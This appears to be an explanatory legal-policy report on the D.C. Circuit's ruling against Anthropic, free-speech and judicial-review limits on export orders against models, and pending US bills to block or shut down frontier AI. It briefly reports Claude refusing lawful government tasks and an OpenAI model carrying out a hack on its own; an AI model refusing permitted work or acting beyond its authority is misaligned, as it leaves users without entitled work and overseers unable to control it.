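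The refusal mattered in practice because the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended in early September, three weeks before the ruling, so even if Anthropic had won, the Pentagon would already have mostly replaced Claude.

The same three judges heard arguments on 19 May. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

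### The majority's reading

Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote the majority opinion. He took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive or secrecy. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

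On that reading, Anthropic's ordinary work on Claude could qualify. The company trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and the D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The court also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

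Bot Mutiny identifies this as the operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic put into the record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

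This would be weak evidence that Anthropic planned to disable Claude during a mission, but the majority did not need such evidence. A model that refuses a lawful task has already denied the military a function, whatever its developer intended. The government's case therefore depends heavily on the broad definition.

It also made Anthropic's best factual argument less useful. The company said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in models installed on military systems. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". His reply is reasonable, because although the Pentagon can test and reject a new version, it would then be left with an ageing model while its opponents used better ones.

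Katsas said courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on questions involving "assessments of national security", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. Deference helped the Pentagon most on the questions of how serious the risk was and what to do about it. But Katsas worked out the meaning of "manipulate" and "deny" himself, using the ordinary tools of legal interpretation.

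The act also required Hegseth to consider milder measures. The majority accepted that he could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor. This reasoning is partly persuasive, because ending Anthropic's own contracts would not have removed Claude from other companies' products. But almost any careful alternative involves some delay and expense. If officials can reject an alternative for those reasons, the requirement to consider milder measures doesn't restrain them much.

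### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the act did not authorise the exclusion. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also relied on the act's legislative history, which she thought showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors".

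According to the Clearinghouse summary, she thought Anthropic fell within the definition. This appears to be an error in the summary, perhaps a missing "not", because she argues the opposite in the passages of the dissent that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote.

Her reading gives the word "maliciously" a purpose. If any control over a product's design counts as manipulation, then so does adding an unwanted function, with or without malice, and Congress had no need to include the word. The majority's reading also comes close to describing ordinary software development, since every developer designs a product to control what it does.

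Her reading has weaknesses too. The same list includes "extract data", which doesn't specify a motive. Congress could have kept "subvert" from the older statute if it wanted to cover only hostile acts, and the text contains no requirement of deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats. Judges disagree about how much weight to give such statements, but here the statements would help explain why Congress changed the wording.

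### A supplier that enforces its licence

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon translation software under a licence for 5,000 users. The software blocks anyone beyond that number from logging in, as the contract says it will. During a crisis, the Pentagon wants 20,000 users and thinks the limit is unreasonable.

On the majority's reading, the company fits the definition because it has set up the software to deny someone its use, even though it is open about the limit. Henderson objected that under this rule a contractor that is "willing and able" to enforce such a restriction poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. On her reading, the company is simply enforcing its contract. Both readings would cover the company if it had secretly programmed the software to fail during a pay dispute.

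Even if the definition is met, the Pentagon would have to show that an exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available. This protects the translation company fairly well, because buying more licences is an obvious milder measure. It gives much less protection to a supplier with a red line, a use that it won't permit at any price, because the Pentagon can't remove that restriction by paying more.

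The rule is harder to apply if the software does nothing to enforce the licence. If a contract forbids using the software in interrogations, but the software can't detect where it is being used, the company has refused permission without designing the product to prevent the use. Anthropic's two red lines worked much like this on military systems, where the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were purely contractual. The D.C. Circuit majority instead emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude and the company's control over future versions. Oddly for a security law, a supplier that never updates its product might therefore be safer from exclusion than one that keeps improving it.

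OpenAI's arrangement fits the majority's definition even better than Anthropic's does. If OpenAI controls its cloud safeguards as it says, it may be able to block a military request directly. The Pentagon agreed to this and has no obvious reason to object now. But if the Pentagon changed its mind, OpenAI's openness about its safeguards would not be a defense under section 4713.

### The critics and the best defence

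Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk "being designated a national security threat" itself. CCIA similarly fears that the ruling has turned a protection against foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers. If the government labels a company a security risk, the company may lose some of its other customers as well as the contract. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* adds that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

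The threat of exclusion is probably greatest for a company that already has a contract. A new supplier can read the "all lawful uses" term and decline the contract. An existing supplier may have already hired staff and built products for military work when it disagrees with the Pentagon about what its contract allows, and it now has a stronger reason to give in.

One argument for the ruling is that a commander whose software won't carry out an order has the same problem whether the supplier is a saboteur or a company with sincere principles. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer was responding to the California judgment, but he had also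 filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

This is a convincing reason for the Pentagon to stop depending on Anthropic, including through its contractors, but a less convincing reason to read the act as broadly as the majority did. The Pentagon can write the terms it needs into future contracts and tell contractors which software they may not use on its projects. This might be slower, but it would not require officials to call an open disagreement over contract terms a supply-chain risk.

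### Notice and free speech

Anthropic argued that Hegseth had no good reason to skip advance notice. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because an earlier hearing would not have helped the company. The Pentagon had sent a fuller notice with supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had still refused on 3 June to change his decision. The majority also rejected the constitutional due process claim, holding that the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic after the decision.

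The reasoning on harmless error is open to doubt. By the time Anthropic could respond, Hegseth had publicly committed himself and the Pentagon had begun removing Claude. An official who has already taken a public position may be much harder to persuade than one who has not yet decided. The 180-day removal period weakens the claim of urgency here too, although the Pentagon might have wanted to stop new uses immediately. The result is also in tension with the same court's decision, five weeks earlier, that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai first.

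Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In a passage reproduced on Reason, he pointed out that Anthropic had promoted AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a large contract in July 2025. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay on AI weapons, and acted only when Amodei refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post because the post also directly addressed that refusal.

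The timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the exclusion. It doesn't fully explain why Hegseth chose this punishment instead of ending the contract in the ordinary way. Michael's memorandum had listed Anthropic's statements to the press among his reasons for distrusting the company, and Lin had concluded from much of the same evidence that the government was retaliating for speech.

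However, Lin and Katsas were reviewing different measures. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, both much harder to explain as a response to a failed military contract. She also required the government to prove that it would have acted without the speech, whereas Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Henderson did not reach the question.

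### What the two rulings allow

Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. The section 4713 designation remains in force despite her judgment, and his ruling doesn't revive the section 3252 designation she cancelled.

The Pentagon can therefore refuse to buy from Anthropic and keep Claude out of contractors' work for it. It still can't enforce Hegseth's wider ban, so contractors can use Claude in their other business, including work for other agencies where the contract permits it. Anthropic can also keep selling to everyone else.

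It's less clear whether a contractor's programmers may use Claude as a general tool while writing software for the Pentagon. Government lawyers conceded that the section 3252 designation did not prevent this, because Anthropic would not formally be a subcontractor. Section 4713 also refers to subcontracts, but the D.C. Circuit described the risk as the integration of Claude into the Pentagon's systems "by the Department or its contractors". MeriTalk reported in April that the label blocks the use of Anthropic's models on defence contracts. A cautious contractor would avoid using Claude in the finished product or in making it.

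Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to do so. The law does not require this, but a company may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove that it never used the model on a military project. Anthropic can therefore lose private business even if the exclusion is limited to Pentagon work.

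Other agency heads could now try to exclude Anthropic under section 4713, citing the majority's broad definition. Each would need to make a separate finding about the risk to national security. An agency covered by Lin's injunction could not simply use the section to carry out Trump's original order.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their ruling, or all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case *en banc*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. It also challenges the rulings on harmless error and free speech. On due process, it complains that an American company received "less procedural protection than purported foreign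 terrorist organizations".

"Virtually unchecked" is a slight overstatement, because the secretary must still make the written findings and eventually hear from the supplier. But a court that reads the definition broadly and defers to the secretary about the danger will rarely have much reason to overturn the findings.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably grant one. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. If the court agrees to rehear the case, it would normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon's exclusion would stay in force unless the court also suspended it. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

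## Free speech and judicial review as limits on a ban

In its cases against the Pentagon, Anthropic used the First Amendment to defend what its executives had said about AI. A developer could also use it to defend a model, by arguing that its weights or answers are speech. As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether an order like the one against Fable 5 violates the First Amendment. The closest precedents concern a magazine article, encryption programs and a video app.

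### Prior restraint and levels of scrutiny

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the 1971 case over the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, two justices wrote that the government could block publication only if disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

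A licensing system can also be a prior restraint if officials decide who may speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required safeguards for such systems. The restraint must be brief, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the speech should be suppressed.

For other restrictions on speech, judges ask whether the rule depends on what people say. A ban on songs about a war is content-based and must pass strict scrutiny, so it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A volume limit for all concerts is content-neutral and faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to advance an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The government usually loses under strict scrutiny and often wins under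 intermediate scrutiny.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The magazine case mentioned earlier, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), is a rare example of a judge approving a prior restraint. The federal court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* from publishing the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. The judge thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner, though he didn't think it would let anyone build one in a basement.

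He relied on what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which described past events, and pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited disclosing bomb data.

The magazine asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that "the secret is out". The government later dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* No appeals court decided whether the judge was right.

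Commerce could use the judge's reasoning about dead ends, because a model can also combine scattered facts and save an attacker time. But the judge blocked only certain passages, after the government presented detailed expert evidence, and a statute covered exactly that information. Commerce, by contrast, cut off foreign access to two entire models by letter. Anthropic's evidence that other models could find the same software flaws resembles the magazine's argument that the secret was already out. A court could test Anthropic's claim by having someone give the same code to several models, whereas the judge had to compare the article with a large technical literature.

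### Source code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish the program and, at first, even his academic paper about it. Responsibility for civilian encryption later moved to the Commerce Department, which regulated it under the Export Administration Regulations, the same regulations it used against Anthropic.

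A panel of the Ninth Circuit held 2–1 in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) that the licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority treated the code as speech because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was controlling only what the code could do, but the majority rejected the idea that "one drop" of functionality removes all protection. It found the regulations unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no deadline once an application went to the president, and allowed no judicial review of the final decision.

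The dissenting judge replied that most people want encryption code so they can encrypt things. He accepted that academics sometimes use it to communicate, but thought exporting it was normally more like supplying a tool.

The ruling is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it that September to rehear the case with more judges and then never decided the case. The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding precedent in Ohio and three other states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must also show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". The Commerce Department had amended the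 regulations by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were valid.

Developers have found it much easier to establish that code can be speech than to win cases on that basis. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites several later cases in which judges upheld restrictions because of what the software did. In one, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but the court upheld the indictment.

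### The TikTok law

In 2024 Congress made it illegal to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless the app's American operation was separated from Chinese control. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because Congress's aim of stopping China from collecting Americans' data was unrelated to the content of the videos. The D.C. Circuit had already ruled in 2024 that the law would survive even strict scrutiny.

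The ruling helps the government in two ways. The Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgment about national security without proof that China had yet taken TikTok's data. It also held that a law can pass intermediate scrutiny even if a less restrictive option exists.

However, the justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their holding and said that a law against any other speaker would need a separate analysis. Congress had passed the TikTok law by large bipartisan majorities after years of investigation, whereas Commerce acted against Fable 5 three days after the model's launch, without a vote in Congress. Anthropic, unlike TikTok's owner, is also an American company. A court might still defer to Commerce's technical judgment, but it would have less basis for doing so.

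### Published weights

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are functional. People write source code partly for each other to read, but they don't share weights to explain ideas. Weights are billions of numbers, and even an expert can learn almost nothing from them without running the model or analysing them with other software. They mainly serve to make a computer do something, so they are more like object code than source code.

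Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. A padlock isn't speech, even though handing it over may be the best way to show someone how it works. If that made it speech, the First Amendment would protect practically every object.

The digital-rights group EFF, which challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that code is still speech and that people need access to language models to express themselves freely. This argument is strongest when it doesn't depend on people being able to read the weights. Banning a vinyl record would ban the music on it, even though nobody can read the grooves. Researchers also publish weights so that others can test their findings, and the Ninth Circuit panel cited this kind of checking as one reason to protect source code.

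Rozenshtein accepts part of this argument. He writes that the government couldn't ban a video game just because the game's file is object code, and that a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. But he answers that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That answer is less convincing for a journalist who doesn't want a company to see her questions, or a researcher who needs to change the model to study it.

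The comparison with a record is also imperfect, because a record holds a fixed work that someone composed, while a model can write a poem for one person and code for a cyberattack for another. A court would probably be reluctant to ignore the expressive uses of weights or to treat weights like an ordinary book, so it might follow the Sixth Circuit and apply intermediate scrutiny. A ban on publishing one model with proven dangerous abilities would then have a good chance of being upheld, especially since nobody can reverse the release. A general licence requirement with no criteria or deadline for decisions would have the same defects as the encryption rules in *Bernstein*.

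Mark and Scher agree that weights are probably unprotected, but think the algorithms for training and running a model probably are protected, because engineers write and discuss them. On that view, the government could stop a developer from posting a model but would find it much harder to stop a paper that explains how to train one.

BIS avoided the constitutional question in its 2025 control on weights by exempting open-weight models. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS as saying that the benefits of publishing such weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". This reason doesn't depend on the Constitution, and the word "currently" left BIS free to reconsider.

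### API access

The First Amendment may make it harder for the government to restrict API access than published weights. Someone who loses API access can no longer ask the model questions or read its answers, and Rozenshtein concedes that this may violate users' rights. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information, and in the TikTok case it accepted that losing a platform burdens its users.

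The government could reply that the June order covered only foreigners. Foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, as the Court noted in the TikTok case. But the Ninth Circuit panel held in *Bernstein* that an American speaker is entitled to reach a foreign audience. Foreigners living in the United States generally have speech rights too. Americans also lost Fable 5. The government would blame this on Anthropic's inability to separate foreign customers from American ones, but officials gave the company only 90 minutes to do so, which weakens that argument.

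A judge would then have to decide whether the order was content-neutral. Commerce would say that it was worried about cyberattacks, not the model's opinions. But the Court considered the TikTok law neutral partly because the company could not escape it by changing its speech. Anthropic got Fable 5 back partly by training a classifier that blocks certain answers, which makes the order look more like a restriction on content. Calling those answers tools may not help the government, because the Court also treats some rules that target the "function or purpose" of speech as content-based.

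Under intermediate scrutiny, preventing cyberattacks is plainly an important interest. The harder issue is how much speech the order restricted to prevent them. Lawyers and translators lost access to the model because of a technique for finding flaws in code. A judge might tolerate this for a few days while experts investigate, but would have more reason to object if it continued after they had found a narrower fix. Anthropic would also argue that the order achieved little if attackers could use other models. The government doesn't have to address every part of a problem at once, though a judge may be suspicious if it singles out one company without a good reason.

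Mark and Scher are more optimistic about a licensing system designed in advance. They think courts would probably accept one with clear standards, quick decisions, judicial review and a duty on the government to justify each refusal. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent, so it might not have to wait for a model to cause a disaster before restricting it.

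The June order, which had no end date and no published standard behind it, met almost none of those conditions.

### Outputs

*AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that most current proposals to regulate what AI systems write, such as bans on expert advice, are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. TechFreedom is particularly concerned that each party would have to trust its opponents with the power to decide what AI may say.

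Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion about protection on narrower grounds. They doubt that a model has speech rights of its own, but think that a person who uses one to write something is still speaking, even if the result isn't quite what the person intended. The First Amendment also protects readers, including Americans who want to read foreign propaganda. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Courts protect corporate speech partly because corporations are made up of people, and that reason doesn't support the claim that models have rights.

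Even if outputs are protected speech, the government could restrict some of them. An order to block outputs containing working attacks on hospital equipment would be openly content-based but narrow, like the injunction against parts of the *Progressive* article. The government could more easily present an order against the whole model as content-neutral, but it would have much more trouble presenting that order as narrow. It would probably have a better chance in court with the narrower order if it could define the dangerous answers clearly and show that the developer could block them.

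### The exemption from ordinary judicial review

Anthropic won much of its California case under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but a company challenging an export order can't normally rely on that law. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most functions under ECRA from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. The exceptions concern proceedings to impose penalties.

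The exemption is older than ECRA. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes Commerce's decisions under an earlier export statute as "nearly impossible to challenge effectively in court". The same year, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, called the exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it. Congress instead put a similar one into ECRA in 2018. The exemption has some justification, because a technology that leaves the country during a lawsuit may be impossible to get back, but a judge can address that danger by leaving an order in force while the case continues.

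A company can still claim that an export order violates the Constitution. It might argue that the order restricts speech, that the company had no fair chance to respond, or that officials were retaliating against it. The lack of ordinary judicial review may even help the speech argument, because it was one of the reasons the Ninth Circuit panel struck down the encryption rules.

A company can also argue that officials acted entirely outside their statutory powers, but such claims are very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited them to cases where an agency goes wholly beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. Although ECRA doesn't obviously authorise controls on remote access, it doesn't specifically prohibit them. A judge who thought Commerce had misread the law could therefore still be unable to block the controls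 through such a claim.

If Commerce had relied on IEEPA, the Administrative Procedure Act would have applied, as it did when TikTok challenged Commerce's prohibitions in 2020. Avoiding that Act is a considerable advantage of export law, even for officials who know their interpretation is doubtful.

A developer's remaining option is to disobey the order and contest it when the government seeks a penalty. The developer would then get a hearing, but its executives would risk prosecution.

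### Secret evidence

In a lawsuit over an export order, some of the government's evidence might be classified. The government may have good reason to keep it secret, since a public description of a jailbreak could teach people how to do it. But a developer that doesn't know what the alleged danger is can't easily show that the government has exaggerated it.

In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court decided on the public record without considering the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns", though he thought that Congress or the courts might find a fair way to handle it. The government could do without its secret evidence because it had a large public record about TikTok, but it might have had little public evidence about a model that had been on sale for three days.

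### Who can sue

The developer is the obvious plaintiff, and under *Bernstein* it could challenge a licensing system that restricts speech without first applying for a licence. But Anthropic chose to negotiate, and it had ways other than a lawsuit to put pressure on officials. Dozens of cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026).

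If the developer won't sue, a customer who sues instead must show standing, which means that the order harmed it and that a court could remedy the harm. The TikTok case gives customers some support, because the Supreme Court considered the claims of people who made videos for the app, although the law didn't regulate them. A business that lost a model it had paid for, as Legion LegalTech did, also has a concrete injury. The government could argue that the developer caused the harm by cutting off more people than the order required. It could also argue that a ruling for the customer wouldn't help, since a developer still negotiating might keep the model offline anyway.

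The government can also end a case by lifting the order. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023), a Western District of Texas case about files for 3D-printed guns, government lawyers argued that the constitutional claims were moot because the State Department no longer controlled the files. Judges sometimes hear such cases anyway if officials could easily repeat what they did. An 18-day order against an AI model would be a good candidate for that exception, but a court can apply it only if the plaintiff continues the suit. Legion had little reason to do so once it had the model back.

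### The major-questions argument

A developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which came up in the tariff case, to challenge an order issued under ECRA, because the statute never mentions remote access to AI models. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning behind the June letter could extend to any company that offers AI products through the cloud. Mark and Scher think an agency would need new legislation to run a licensing system for models, because of the doctrine and other parts of administrative law.

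The government's reply starts with the text of ECRA, which gives the president "broad legislative authority" over exports of dual-use items, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, and specifically calls for controls on emerging technologies. Congress could hardly have listed technologies that didn't exist yet. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless similarly describes the government's argument that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

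Harvard Law Review adds that Congress appears to have accepted BIS's broad definition of an export by leaving it in place. But the same argument can help a developer, because by 2018 BIS had told companies for nine years that remote computing wasn't an export, and Congress left that position in place too.

The government would also argue that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply in national security cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. Three justices then applied it to tariffs in 2026, so the point is unsettled. A court might also decide that a temporary order about two models is too small to raise a major question, even if the legal theory behind it could apply to a whole industry.

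A developer would have a good chance with this argument in an ordinary administrative case. Under ECRA, though, it would probably have to make the narrow claim that officials acted entirely outside their powers. The major questions doctrine helps to show that Congress never clearly authorised an order, but to win, the developer would need to find a statutory provision that forbids the order.

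## Proposed laws that would let the government block a model

Congress wrote the export, emergency and procurement laws for other purposes, and officials have had to stretch them to cover frontier models. Several bills would instead give the government explicit power to block a dangerous model. Congress had passed none of them as of early December 2026.

Proposals to let the government block a model date back to at least September 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed keeping advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria. The Department of Energy would have run the tests, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Interest grew after the June order and again in July, when an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*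 (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the hack to one of the bills below.

### The proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI said Congress should not pass that draft without stronger federal powers and more room for state laws. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

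The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending also need an assessment by an "independent verification organisation", a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The assessor considers whether, given the developer's precautions, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

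Commerce could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach. But if training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

The bill also includes an emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the bill a "visibility bill at heart" with a strong government power attached. Developers would have to report incidents such as stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was harmed, but according to the commentary, the government could act only on large events.

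Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, although the White House denies that it approves releases.

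The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the companies' own staff used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of how those models are developed. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the center to ban fully automated AI research.

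Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

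Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said this last provision's wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. No revised text is known as of early December.

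| Proposal | Models covered | Who decides | What must be shown | When | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 training operations (July text) | Commerce | A catastrophic risk, for an emergency block | Block, with no approval needed first | Revised version keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Commerce | The developer must qualify for approval | Approval before release | Keeps stronger state laws |
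| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, including those in internal use | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger; for an emergency halt, serious and immediate danger | Tests before use, plus emergency halts | Keeps stronger state laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The most powerful systems | Homeland security secretary | That the system can cause catastrophic harm | Slowdown or shutdown by order | Unclear |
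| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Block by court order | Overrides some state laws; wording under revision |

Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so officials can prolong a block by not deciding. An emergency order needs an end date or a regular review to avoid the same problem, and the June order had neither.

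The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process", but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) does not explain how a developer could contest a halt. If a new law did not address appeals, a developer could normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act after the decision and ask a judge to suspend it. Even that would be much better for developers than export law, which exempts most decisions from that Act. The July FRONTIER text goes further by requiring public notice and comment for the regulations Commerce would write under it.

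### One disputed model under each bill

Suppose each bill is fully in force, and a large US company plans to start selling API access to a new model on Monday. The Wednesday before, an outside tester tells officials that the model wrote a working attack on software used in many hospitals. The developer replies that two rival models already on sale can write the same attack.

The company needs no approval under the FRONTIER Act, so Commerce would have to act before Monday to stop the launch. The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One attack that disabled hospitals across the country might qualify, but a thousand unrelated break-ins at small clinics probably wouldn't, even if together they did as much harm.

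The July text is unclear about whether a developer could defend its model by showing that rival models offer the same help. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and the developer would say that anyone can get it from a competitor. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so officials could argue that Congress did not want developers to excuse each other's dangerous products. This is one of the more important details for the sponsors to clarify, because Anthropic's best defence of Fable 5 in June was that other models could find the same flaws. The defence would be much weaker if the model could carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight, because the text sets no public-availability condition for that risk.

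The July text defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". If the danger met that definition, Commerce would have a good basis for using the emergency power. But it would need evidence beyond the tester's claim, because an attack that works in a laboratory does not prove that a criminal could disable 50 hospitals at once.

Under MONITOR, by contrast, the company couldn't launch on Monday unless it already had approval. If it didn't, officials could take the time to investigate. An independent verification organisation would assess the model, and the developer would have to satisfy the regulator. Any remaining doubt would probably count against the developer. If the regulator had already approved the model, it would have to decide whether the new finding was serious enough to justify withdrawing the approval or using another power to block the launch.

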